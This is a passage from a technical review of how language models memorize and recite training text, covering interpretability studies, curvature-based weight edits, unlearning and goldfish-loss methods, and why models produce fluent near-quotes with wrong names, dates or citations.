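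Better models memorized more. The researchers inserted passages at three points in training, and the model could recite more after the same number of exposures when the passages were inserted later. The 2.8-billion-parameter model memorized more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Shuffled text was harder to memorize than normal English in all but one comparison. If models stored each passage under a unique label, shuffled text should have been easy to memorize, because its token combinations are unusual. Normal English leaves less to memorize, since the model can already predict part of it.

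Huang and colleagues used activation patching on a 160-million-parameter model as it recited, replacing states in the prompt, one at a time, with states from random text. Some recited tokens changed, but those that stayed the same whichever state was replaced tended to follow from nearby text, as a closing bracket follows from an opening one. Fewer tokens depended on the prompt as the recitation went on, and no single state in the prompt determined the whole passage.

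The prompt also did not need to be exact. The first Harry Potter novel opens with Mr and Mrs Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive, who are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The 6.9-billion-parameter model still produced this ending when the prompt had "The Dursley family", "number ten" or "Oak Street", but not when it had "Mr and Mrs Kingsley". The model was retrieving exact wording through something closer to the prompt's meaning, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that treats wording and meaning as separate.

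Huang and colleagues used patching to test more directly how much machinery the two versions of a model shared. The version not trained on the passages already predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens. For the rest, the researchers copied states into it from the version trained on the passages. This could make it produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. They then copied only the input to an attention or MLP layer, leaving the untrained-on version to compute the layer's output with its own weights. In most layers, this achieved more than half the effect of copying the output as well, so weights not trained on a passage could perform much of the computation used to recite it.

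In a few low layers the figure was only about 30%, so training on the passages had probably changed those layers more. Stoehr and colleagues had also found signs of memorization in low layers. Huang and colleagues also froze the attention heads and trained only the MLPs. With frequent repetition, the model still learned to recite about 40 tokens on average, or 80% of what it learned with all its weights trainable. They conclude that memorizing a passage requires changes to MLPs but can mostly reuse existing attention patterns. However, the MLPs had an advantage because they held about twice as many weights as the attention heads (35% of the total against 17%).

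Finally, the researchers tested three methods that appeared to erase passages from GPT-Neo 125M. After the first two, which retrained all or some of the weights, the model could still recite 22% of the passages from the original prompts. When they tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt, the share rose to 56%. The third method, which removed selected neurons, prevented recitation more reliably but often left the model repeating itself. In one case, the model no longer continued Shakespeare's first sonnet from its third line, but it finished the passage word for word when given a longer prompt.

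These results favour the single-predictor hypothesis, since the model gets the easy tokens right through ordinary prediction, and training has to add only the tokens that ordinary prediction would get wrong.

### Starting a recitation and continuing it

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for circuits in GPT-Neo 125M. A circuit is a small set of connections between components that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could recite and shortened each prompt until the model's output diverged from the original. At that point, a single token determines whether the model continues the memorized text or writes something new. For example, in an entry about a South Korean fencer, the memorized text has a full stop after "fencer", but the model predicted "who".

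Lasy and colleagues found that a circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, largely controlled whether the model chose the memorized token. Another circuit of 14 connections controlled whether it then stayed on the memorized path. The larger circuit also controlled this second step, and disrupting it partway through a recitation cut the share of correct next tokens from 97% to 12%. The smaller circuit only partly affected whether recitation began. They suggest that a compact mechanism triggers recitation, while the text itself is spread through the model.

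The researchers were right to be sceptical of the 14-connection circuit. Replacing the connections' normal activity with zeros or averages, instead of activity from carefully matched prompts, made both circuits perform poorly. The choice between a full stop and "who" also reveals little about where a model stores a name or a date. If the trigger is real, access to stored content is separate from the content itself, as in Jang and colleagues' results on capitals. A model could use the same arrangement for both facts and wording.

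Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, asked whether different kinds of recitation look different inside a language model. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify the grids that attention heads produce, which show how much each token draws on each earlier one. The grids came from Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. The classifiers did poorly when the categories were the recite, reconstruct and recollect groups of Prashanth and colleagues plus text the model had not memorized. Their accuracy score (F1) on the worst category was 64.7 out of 100.

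They scored at least 89.0 on all three categories of a simpler scheme: text the model has not memorized; "guess" passages, whose endings are largely predictable from their beginnings; and "recall" passages, which are all other memorized text. The simpler scheme still did better after a correction for three categories being easier to sort than four. Heavily copied passages did not produce a distinctive attention pattern, so repetition seems to make recall more likely without changing how it works.

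Attention in the lower layers distinguished the guessed passages, often through direct links to similar text in the prefix. For recalled passages, the last few layers mattered more, and each token there drew on the ones just before it. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) also found a difference in late layers, where noise disturbed a model's activity more for memorized sequences than for others. Dentan and colleagues note that 54% of the passages in the study by Stoehr and colleagues were computer code, which has a strict format. The early attention head may therefore have more to do with guessing than with recall. The evidence from attention patterns is indirect, since the image networks show which patterns distinguish the categories, and the researchers did not switch off any layers to see whether recitation stopped.

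### One location or two

Researchers studying facts and those studying passages used different methods, which may explain why they point to different parts of the network. Those studying facts mostly tested which states could restore a one-word answer, and they located facts in middle-layer MLPs. Those studying passages mostly used gradients, switched off heads or compared attention patterns, and they located passages in early attention heads or the last few layers. Hase and colleagues traced only MLPs and Dentan and colleagues examined only attention, so neither could have found what the other did.

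The studies also used models of different sizes. Meng and colleagues and Hase and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 6 billion parameters, while Stoehr and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues used one with 125 million, and Huang and colleagues did most of their patching on one with 160 million. Even the largest model studied, with 12 billion parameters, is far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and larger models may distribute wording and facts differently across the network.

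Attention heads and MLPs may also be two parts of one system. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), attention heads learned to represent which sequence the model was processing, and MLPs used that information to predict the next token. The head that picks out a passage's rare words could be identifying the passage, and the experiment with frozen attention suggests that MLPs use that information to predict the next token. Models may recall facts in much the same way, since a name like "Space Needle" is a pair of distinctive words that the MLPs use as a key to look up the fact.

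The evidence currently favors shared machinery, mainly because Huang and colleagues compared two versions of each model that differed only in the passages they had seen. There could still be some specialization in the low layers that changed most, and perhaps in the last few layers. But their experiment compared recitation with general language ability, not with memory for facts.

None of these studies traced both a fact and a passage stating that fact in the same model. A researcher could do this with Roosevelt's speech by patching the model as it reaches "December" in the recitation, and again as it answers a question about the date of the attack. If the same states supplied the "7" both times, the model probably wouldn't store the wording and the fact separately. Different states would be harder to interpret, because three prompts about the Eiffel Tower led to three different layers. To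 suggest separate storage, the states used for reciting and answering would have to differ more than the states used for two phrasings of the same question.

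## Whether exact recall can be removed while facts remain

Damage can show that two abilities are separate even if nobody can locate either one. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) reports that some patients can speak but not sing after a brain injury, while others with injuries elsewhere show the reverse. Neurologists call this a double dissociation. In a language model, the two abilities would be reciting a passage and knowing the facts in it.

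Damage that impairs one ability and spares the other is much weaker evidence of separate storage if the reverse hasn't also been shown, because the impaired ability may just be harder. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), researchers deleted a quarter of the parameters in the memory component of some small models. The models still recalled single facts 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy on questions that chained two facts together fell from 80.7% to 52.4%, even though both tasks used the same memory. Reciting 50 tokens in a row is also harder than producing one name, so damage could impair exact recall more than recall of facts even if both rely on the same memory.

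The comparison with patients also has limits. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applied a test for human language disorders to damaged models. Damage to attention caused different symptoms from damage to feed-forward layers, but the symptoms occurred in combinations unlike those seen in patients. A double dissociation in a model would be evidence that it has separate parts, but not necessarily the parts that psychologists describe in people.

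### Loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove recitation in general, rather than particular passages. Their method relies on loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's predictions worsen as its weights move away from their trained values. A "direction" here is a pattern of small changes to many weights at once. If training has left the weights at the bottom of a valley, a step of size *ε* in some direction has this effect:

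rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × *ε*²

A small change to the model's weights raises the loss a lot where the curvature is high and hardly affects it where the curvature is low.

Merullo and colleagues looked for memorized text in the weight directions where the loss curvature, averaged over a large sample of text, was lowest. The loss on a single memorized passage is sharply curved, since a small change to the weights it depends on can make the model lose the exact sequence. But different passages depend on different directions, so the curvature from any one passage is small in the average.

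Suppose the sample has 1,000 passages. One direction matters only for reciting a single passage, and its curvature is 100 for that passage and zero for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. The grammar direction ranks ten times higher, although the recited passage is far more sensitive to the first direction. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, make the general argument that averaging over *N* examples divides the contribution of a single-example direction by about *N*, while the contributions of shared directions add up.

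An exact calculation is impractical for a large model. For a matrix of 10 million weights, it would need a table with 100 trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) uses two much smaller tables instead. Merullo and colleagues ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded how the inputs to each MLP matrix *W* vary together, and how the gradients at its output do. Each table yields a set of natural directions, called eigenvectors, with a number for the strength of each. Pairing an output direction *uᵢ* with an input direction *vⱼ* gives one component of the matrix:

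*W* = sum of *Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼ*ᵀ, where the curvature of each component ≈ *λᵢμⱼ*

*Cᵢⱼ* is the amount of that component in the matrix, and *λᵢ* and *μⱼ* are the strengths of its two directions. The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. The calculation needs no list of memorized passages, although the researchers used one to choose the layers.

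### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues tested recitation by giving the model 64 tokens of a memorized training passage and asking for the next 48. They also tested 512 historical quotations, but only on their last eight tokens. The table compares their edit with Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that switches off selected weights to make a model forget a given list of passages.

| Test | Original model | K-FAC edit | Balanced Subnet |
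|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| TriviaQA, closed-book facts | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, closed-book facts | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |

In the main tests, the model's scores after the K-FAC edit were 74% to 86% of the original scores on closed-book facts, 93% to 99% on open-book questions and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning, but only 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

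Rare kinds of fact suffered most. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely moved. (The ranking of facts from rare to common is rough, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.)

The edited model still wrote fluently, and some of its failed recitations were near-quotes. Given the first words of the first Harry Potter novel, it continued "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they", adding "London", which isn't in the original sentence. Given Emily Dickinson's "'Heaven'—is what I cannot", it wrote "go! The Earth—is what I know!", which keeps her punctuation and manner but replaces "reach!" and the apple on the tree. The model got only one or two tokens wrong in another 7.7% of the historical quotations.

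### Reading the drop in recall

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the actual tokens, so that mean fell by about 17%. Since general damage breaks long recitations first, it could explain much of the gap between the loss of exact wording and the loss of facts.

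Suppose the edit left the model with an 80% chance of getting each token of a memorized quotation right. It would then complete eight tokens in a row about 17% of the time, close to the 16.1% that Merullo and colleagues found. It would still give a one-token fact 80% of the time, which is within the range for closed-book facts. With a 93% chance per token, it would recite the 48-token passages about 3% of the time. This calculation treats mistakes as independent, which they probably aren't. But it shows that recall could fall to 3.4% for passages and about 80% for facts without the edit harming any single word of a passage more than a fact.

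However, uniform damage cannot be the whole explanation. The model edited with K-FAC did about as well as the original at logical reasoning and lost little when it had a source text to read. Balanced Subnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, to 23.59, yet the model lost hardly any facts. The K-FAC edit did separate abilities, but the clearest division was between retrieving information from the weights and working it out from the context. Arithmetic is an exception, and Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized sums or may rely on specialized directions to calculate them.

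For content retrieved from the weights, survival seems to depend on how widely the model uses the relevant directions. The edited model could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution, just as it could still name a country's largest city. The most familiar wording and facts survived, while obscure examples of each were vulnerable. A single example of surviving wording is weak evidence, but a model that stored wording and facts separately would have no obvious reason to lose obscure examples of both first.

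Balanced Subnet appears to separate exact recall from facts better, since the model lost 94% of the targeted recitations and only 2% to 3% of its score on facts. But when prompted with a memorized passage, the model often produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over, and it may have learned to do so whenever it recognized such a passage. It could also still complete 60% of quotations, which suggests that its ability to recite was largely intact.

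It is also unclear whether curvature is the right way to find memorized text. Merullo and colleagues also deleted the weakest components of the matrices without measuring curvature, and got almost the same results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations. Curvature had a clearer advantage on quotations in a 1-billion-parameter model.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the idea with exact curvature calculations in small networks. They trained an image classifier on photographs and on 500 patches of random noise, whose labels were arbitrary and could only be memorized. When they kept just the 45 or so highest-curvature directions in the first layer, the classifier did almost as well as before on photographs but got fewer than 30% of the noise patches right. The same procedure in the last layer could not separate the two. In small transformers,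 removing low-curvature directions from an MLP layer weakened performance on memorized tasks and improved it on new ones, while removing them from an attention layer made both worse. The idea therefore holds outside Merullo and colleagues' models, though it depends on the layer. But these experiments compared memorization with generalization, and rare facts and recited passages both count as memorization, so the results don't show whether recited passages can be removed while rare facts remain.

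### Facts from the same text

The facts in TriviaQA and PopQA did not come from the passages that Merullo and colleagues tested. A proper dissociation would require a model to lose a text's wording but keep its facts. Research on machine unlearning comes closer to this test. Unlearning methods alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain documents. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced separate scores for a model's ability to continue a document and its ability to answer questions about it. Most of the eight methods they tested reduced both scores, by varying amounts.

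In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) controlled which documents contained each fact. They invented 120 professors and described them in five documents with different styles. Sixty professors appeared in all five, and each document also described 12 who appeared in no other. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on all five documents and tried nine ways of making it unlearn one of them.

Most methods suppressed the document's wording, but some of the facts found only in that document remained. Unlearning cut the model's score on questions about those facts from 83.8 out of 100 to between 24.3 and 55.1, while a model not trained on the document scored 5.2. The methods also weakened the model's knowledge of facts that the other four documents still supported, cutting that score from 98.6 to between 33.5 and 74.0.

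The methods were not designed to preserve the document's own facts. Most of them make its text less probable, and the text contains those facts. The results therefore don't show that wording and facts are inseparable. But a single predictor could also produce these results.

### Wording never stored and wording withheld

A model may fail to recite a passage because it never stored the wording, or because it stored the wording but learned not to produce it.

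Goldfish loss is meant to stop a model from storing complete passages. The training program leaves some tokens out when it calculates the loss:

loss = −(1/|*G*|) × sum of *Gᵢ* log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens)

*Gᵢ* is 0 for a token the program skips and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens not skipped. The model still reads the skipped tokens, but training never corrects its predictions of them. When it later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and one wrong guess can make its output diverge from the original.

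In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used this method for Apertus, two Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They skipped 2% of tokens, chosen by a fixed rule based on the 50 tokens before each one. Identical copies of a passage therefore had the same gaps, so the model could not learn a missing token from another copy.

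The team inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into the training data up to 128 times, then had the models continue each passage for 500 tokens. The overlap with the original averaged about 0.18 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the same as for passages that were not in the training data. The 70-billion-parameter model's longest unbroken match averaged six or seven tokens after 128 exposures, compared with five for passages not in the training data.

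Gaps in 2% of the tokens would not fully explain this, since a model that had learned the other 98% should reproduce stretches of several dozen tokens. The passages were also a tiny part of the 15 trillion training tokens, which may have weakened the model's memory of them, as extra text did in the *Hubble* models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) offers a more direct comparison. An 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary training scored above 0.95 on most of the test passages after 128 exposures, while models trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did as well or better on general tests.

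The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, Apertus largely reproduced 22, all from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Other copies of these works on the web had different line breaks or spacing, which shifted the gaps, so a token missing from one copy was available in another. The method would probably fail on Roosevelt's speech for the same reason.

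Apertus kept its general abilities, but the team did not test whether the models had learned the facts in the Gutenberg passages. A model can also learn a well-known fact from many other documents, in which goldfish loss skips different tokens. The results therefore show that a model can be useful without reciting most of its training text, but not that it can lose a passage's wording while keeping its facts.

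The other method, ParaPO, teaches a model to avoid wording it has already stored. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) collected 16,000 passages that a model could largely reproduce, had another model paraphrase each one, and trained the original model to prefer the paraphrases. In one version, they put either "Copying: No" or "Copying: Yes" in the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. With "Yes", they trained the model to prefer the original wording instead.

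They applied this version to Tulu 3 8B, an open chat model. In one test, they gave the model 64 tokens from a web page and counted how often it reproduced more than half of what followed. In another, they asked it for the opening of a named book or poem and accepted answers that were more than about half right.

| Model and instruction | Web passages copied | Quotations given on request |
|---|---|---|
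| Before ParaPO | 19.9% | 28.0% |
| After ParaPO, "Copying: No" | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| After ParaPO, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1% | 27.5% |

Copying fell to 7.6% under the "No" setting, which told the model not to copy, while the rate of quotation stayed nearly unchanged only under the opposite instruction. No single setting both greatly reduced copying and preserved quotation. But the weights were the same under both instructions, so they must still have contained the wording under the "No" setting. A researcher who tested only that setting could have wrongly concluded that the wording had been removed.

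The same risk applies to models without such a switch. ParaPO without the special instructions cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of quotation from 26.5% to 1.5%, while its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell only from 64.0 to 61.2. The drop in quotation more likely reflects a new preference about what to write than a loss of the stored wording, though the numbers alone would look like strong evidence that exact wording had been removed while facts remained.

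Merullo and colleagues' edit changed the weights directly, but it did not erase everything either. When they varied the starting point of the prompts, as Huang and colleagues had done to test unlearning, the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory.

A model can also retain facts that it has stopped giving in its answers. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), a model that had unlearned a set of news articles scored 40.2 on questions about them. After further training on unrelated instructions, it scored 58.1, so it must have kept some of the facts. Its score for continuing the articles' wording rose only from 12.3 to 14.3. This might mean that the wording was gone and the facts were not. The extra training could also explain the small rise, because it gave the model practice at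 answering questions, not at continuing articles, and Chen and colleagues found that ordinary instruction training reduces copying.

### Removing the facts instead

No experiment seems to have damaged a model so that it lost the facts of a passage but could still recite it. This outcome is also harder to define than losing the wording and keeping the facts, because the facts in a text are part of its wording. A model that had lost the "7" in "December 7" could not recite Roosevelt's sentence correctly. The clearest case would be a model that still recited the full sentence but could not give the date of the attack, however it was asked. Allen-Zhu and Li's models came close to this with their biographies, but because of their training rather than damage, and the models may still have stored the facts.

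The closest thing to a model with phrasing but no facts was deliberately designed that way. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small models to look facts up in a database. For a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the model learns to write "was born on" and then request the date. The training loss excludes the date, so training does little to make the model memorize it. This method excludes mainly tokens that state facts, whereas goldfish loss excludes tokens regardless of their meaning.

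These models matched ordinary ones of the same size on general language tests and stated facts more accurately. The researchers could remove a fact by deleting its database entry. They evaluated prediction of new text, factual accuracy and unlearning, but not recitation of training passages. Without its database, such a model might well reproduce most of a familiar sentence but guess the date, much as in the December 8 quotation.

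In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) assigned each repeated passage its own set of neurons during training, which made the passages easier to remove later without harming the model's general language ability. They found that with ordinary training, memorized passages of natural text became entangled with that ability and were hard to remove.

A network can store wording or facts separately from everything else if its training forces the separation. In ordinary models, researchers have found only half of a double dissociation. These models usually lose the ability to recite text before they lose facts, but they lose rare facts too, and nobody has reliably erased a passage's wording without affecting the facts in that passage.

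## How a fluent near-quote comes to contain a wrong fact

In a near-quote, a model keeps a passage's phrasing but changes a name, date or number. A short calculation shows how this can happen even when the same weights store both the wording and the facts.

### One sentence, token by token

Suppose a model is reciting this invented sentence from the minutes of a society:

"In 1847 the members of the committee met in the town hall at Leeds and elected Mr Harding as chairman."

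In this example, each of the 20 words is one token, and we ignore the full stop. The year, the town and the surname are content slots. A hypothetical model gives the right year a probability of 0.6, the right town 0.4 and the right surname 0.5. In each of the other 17 places, it gives the right word a probability of 0.98. We also assume the tokens are independent, so a mistake in one place doesn't change the chances in another.

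After "In", the model samples a year and gets it right six times out of ten. It then writes 11 ordinary words, up to "at", and makes no mistake in them about 80% of the time. At the town it is more likely to be wrong than right. Three easy words later, it has an even chance of producing the right surname. For the whole sentence:

- All 17 ordinary words right: 0.98¹⁷ ≈ 0.709
- All three slots right: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12
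- Exact sentence: 0.709 × 0.12 ≈ 0.085
- Every ordinary word right, but at least one slot wrong: 0.709 × 0.88 ≈ 0.624

The model therefore produces the exact sentence about 8.5% of the time, while about 62% of its outputs keep every ordinary word but get at least one fact wrong.

This happens because the model's confidence varies from token to token. A model that gave every token in the sentence the same probability, about 0.884, would also produce the exact sentence 8.5% of the time. But only about 4% of its outputs would combine perfect phrasing with a wrong fact, and most of its mistakes would be in ordinary words.

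Real tokens are not independent. A model that writes the wrong year may have started reproducing the minutes of another meeting, and will then probably get the town and surname wrong too. But the least reliable of the three slots is right only 40% of the time, so all three can be right together at most 40% of the time. Even if the errors clustered as much as possible, about 43% of outputs would still have perfect phrasing and a wrong fact.

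Greedy decoding might not help. If "York" were the most probable token, with a probability of 0.45, greedy decoding would put the meeting in York every time.

A single predictor with uneven confidence can thus produce fluent near-quotes without separate stores for wording and meaning.

### Are real models this uneven?

*Entropy* measures how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are. It is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are possible. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the entropy of models' predictions at each position, averaged over 10,000 sentences. The models were more confident on memorized sentences than on unmemorized ones. But dates fall at different positions in different sentences, so these averages would hide a sudden loss of confidence at dates.

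Yizhan Huang and others studied the entropy of the text itself. (This is a different team from Huang, Yang and Potts, who traced recitations in the Pythia models.) In their main experiment, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Memorization Law*, took 300,000 passages from the training data of OLMo 2 7B. They prompted the model with 100 tokens of each and counted the edits needed to turn its next 50 tokens into the original. They then grouped the passages by number of edits, pooled the original tokens in each group, and calculated the entropy of the pool:

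entropy = −sum of *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*) over every token *x*, where *p*(*x*) is the token's share of the pool

The entropy rose almost linearly with the number of edits (a correlation of 0.945), reaching about 11 bits for the passages the model got most wrong. Text with a more varied vocabulary was harder to recite, which fits the idea that names and numbers are weak points.

The result applies to groups of passages, however, and for single passages the correlation was only about 0.6. The team's later version, *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), calls the pattern a "linearity" instead of a law and states that it cannot predict how well a model will recite a particular passage. Group size may also explain part of the pattern. Ten passages contain at most 500 different tokens, which limits their entropy to 9 bits, and the groups with few edits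 were much smaller than the others. The pattern also appeared, with a correlation of 0.965, in benchmark questions that were not in the training data, so it reflects how predictable a text is at least as much as how well the model remembers it.

### References, field by field

An academic reference consists almost entirely of content slots, so it allows a more direct test. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web access, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then checked all 100 references by hand using Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, and 17 described papers that do not exist. The other 68 resembled near-quotes, in that they matched a real paper but had at least one detail wrong.

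References to widely cited papers were more accurate. Niimi measured accuracy by converting each reference and its correct version into vectors and computing their cosine similarity, which rose by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in citations.

Niimi also estimated that at about 90 citations the model begins to shift from making up a reference to recalling it, and that at about 1,250 recall becomes nearly exact. Neither threshold is sharp. The curve Niimi fitted to the scores rises gently, from 0.5 at 90 citations to about 0.8 at 1,250. The higher threshold is the lowest citation count among the nearly perfect references, so references to papers above it could still be wrong. Niimi's examples of errors include papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

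Niimi then scored seven fields in each of the 68 partly wrong references. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citations increased. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people name a paper's title and first author in blog posts, lectures and discussions, but give its page numbers only in reference lists. Some parts of a reference would then appear in the training data far more often than others, which would make the model's confidence as uneven as in the Leeds example.

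The accuracy of the year was barely correlated with citation count (0.04, compared with 0.60 for the title). Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. But the year may have come from the prompt, which specified recent papers and included a template with the year 2023. All four errors that Niimi analyses in detail have the year 2023, although Niimi dates the real papers to between 2020 and 2022.

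Leaving the 15 fully correct references out of the analysis of fields may also have weakened the correlation between citations and correct years. If most of them were to well-known papers, as seems likely, including them would have made the correlation stronger.

The study covers one model, one discipline and 100 references, and uses citation count to estimate how often the model saw each reference. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, more than a year after the model's training data ended, so they include citations the model could not have seen. The order in which the fields became reliable is more believable than the exact thresholds.

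### Meaning that fills the gap

Uneven confidence describes how a near-quote arises, but it doesn't explain why the model fails to produce the right detail or where the wrong one comes from. One possible explanation, based on fuzzy-trace theory, is that the model has kept the gist of the passage, lost the detail, and replaced it with something that fits the gist. If so, the wrong detail should be plausible for the passage, and it should depend little on the prompt's wording, because gist is independent of wording.

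Many errors are plausible in this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports asking three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave wrong titles, but each was about learning or algorithms, Kalai's field. The answers named three different universities. A model with some general knowledge of Kalai and no memory of the dissertation might well respond like this, but so might a single predictor, because words such as "learning" and "algorithms" often appear near Kalai's name.

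The claim that gist is independent of wording is easier to test. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same person or thing. They took the names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Their dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names.

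Pythia 12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but identified Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, as an actor. In a preliminary test on another set of questions, the model answered correctly under only one of the two names in 23.7% of pairs. Across the 13 models, small changes in spelling or punctuation made less difference than pseudonyms, other alternative names or abbreviations.

These changes should not have mattered if the models stored facts completely independently of wording. But the models did not store a separate set of facts for each name either. Nishida and colleagues counted how often each name appeared in the training data of some of the models, and how often the person or thing appeared under any name. For the names Wikipedia uses as article titles, the total count across all names predicted accuracy even after they controlled for the name's own frequency, which added almost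 nothing once they controlled for the total. The correlations were weak (0.148 for the total in Pythia 12B), but they suggest that what a model learns about a person or thing under one name can help it answer questions under another.

Some of the failures may also have little to do with memory for the fact. Pythia 12B had only modest success at judging whether two names referred to the same person or thing. If it never learned that Jack Back is David Guetta, it could have stored Guetta's occupation and still gotten the question wrong.

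### Details from similar records

Another explanation is interference, in which the wrong detail comes from a similar record. If so, researchers should often be able to find a real source for the wrong detail, and errors should become more common as similar records multiply. Interference also explains how a model can make mistakes about famous texts, since repetition strengthens the rival records too.

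The most-cited error that Niimi reports looks like interference. It concerns generative adversarial networks, a technique for generating images. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 got the authors right and named the journal of the 2020 paper, but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The first part is the title of the 2014 paper, and the rest sounds like the title of one of the many surveys of the subject. The page numbers and year matched neither paper.

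The *Hubble* experiments provide stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the training data. Their models did worse on a sentence after training on a near-identical one with the opposite answer.

Research on near-copies suggests why the phrasing survives this kind of confusion. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, inserted artificial 100-token passages into the further training of four small models, with altered copies alongside them. They then measured how well the models' probabilities distinguished the inserted passages from similar ones they had left out. By comparing the results with those for exact repetition, they could express the value of an altered copy as a fraction:

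value of an altered copy = (number of exact copies with the same effect) ÷ (number of altered copies)

When 10 of a passage's 100 tokens were replaced, an altered copy contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to a model's memory of the passage as an exact copy did, depending on the model. Nine such copies would therefore contribute as much as five or six exact ones. With 50 tokens replaced, an altered copy still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much as an exact one.

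Suppose that nine other societies used the same form of words in their minutes, each with its own year, town and chairman. A model trained on all ten sentences would get ten examples of "the members of the committee met in the town hall at", but only one of Leeds. Each of the other sentences would strengthen the model's memory of the shared wording while adding an alternative year, town and chairman. Shilov and colleagues did not test this directly. Their score covers the whole passage, so it doesn't show which tokens the model would get wrong.

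Such near-copies are common. Shilov and colleagues found that in SlimPajama, a large set of training text whose developers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 with at most a tenth of their tokens changed.

They also found that meaning contributed little to this effect. Replacement words that made sense in the passage contributed only slightly more than ones that didn't, and paraphrases helped mainly through the words they shared with the original. Memory for the phrasing therefore seems to build up from overlapping words more than from a shared gist. A model could still use gist to fill a slot once the detail is missing.

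An experiment in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) also helps to separate interference from unpredictability. Models trained repeatedly on strings of random letters. At first they were better at guessing strings that used only two or four different letters, but they were quicker to memorize strings that used 13 or 26 different letters. They memorized the most predictable strings last, and some models never memorized them.

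A likely reason is that short runs of letters are poor cues when the alphabet is small. A two-letter alphabet has only eight possible three-letter runs, so each one recurs throughout a long string with different letters after it. A 26-letter alphabet has 17,576, and most occur once or not at all. If this is right, a model can learn an unpredictable date if the words before it are distinctive enough, but will have more trouble if the same words have preceded several different dates.

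### Details stored but not reached

The right detail may also be in the weights even though the prompt fails to bring it out, in which case a better cue should recover it without further training. Jang and colleagues found this with capitals in a small model, and Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues looked for the same problem in much larger models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026).

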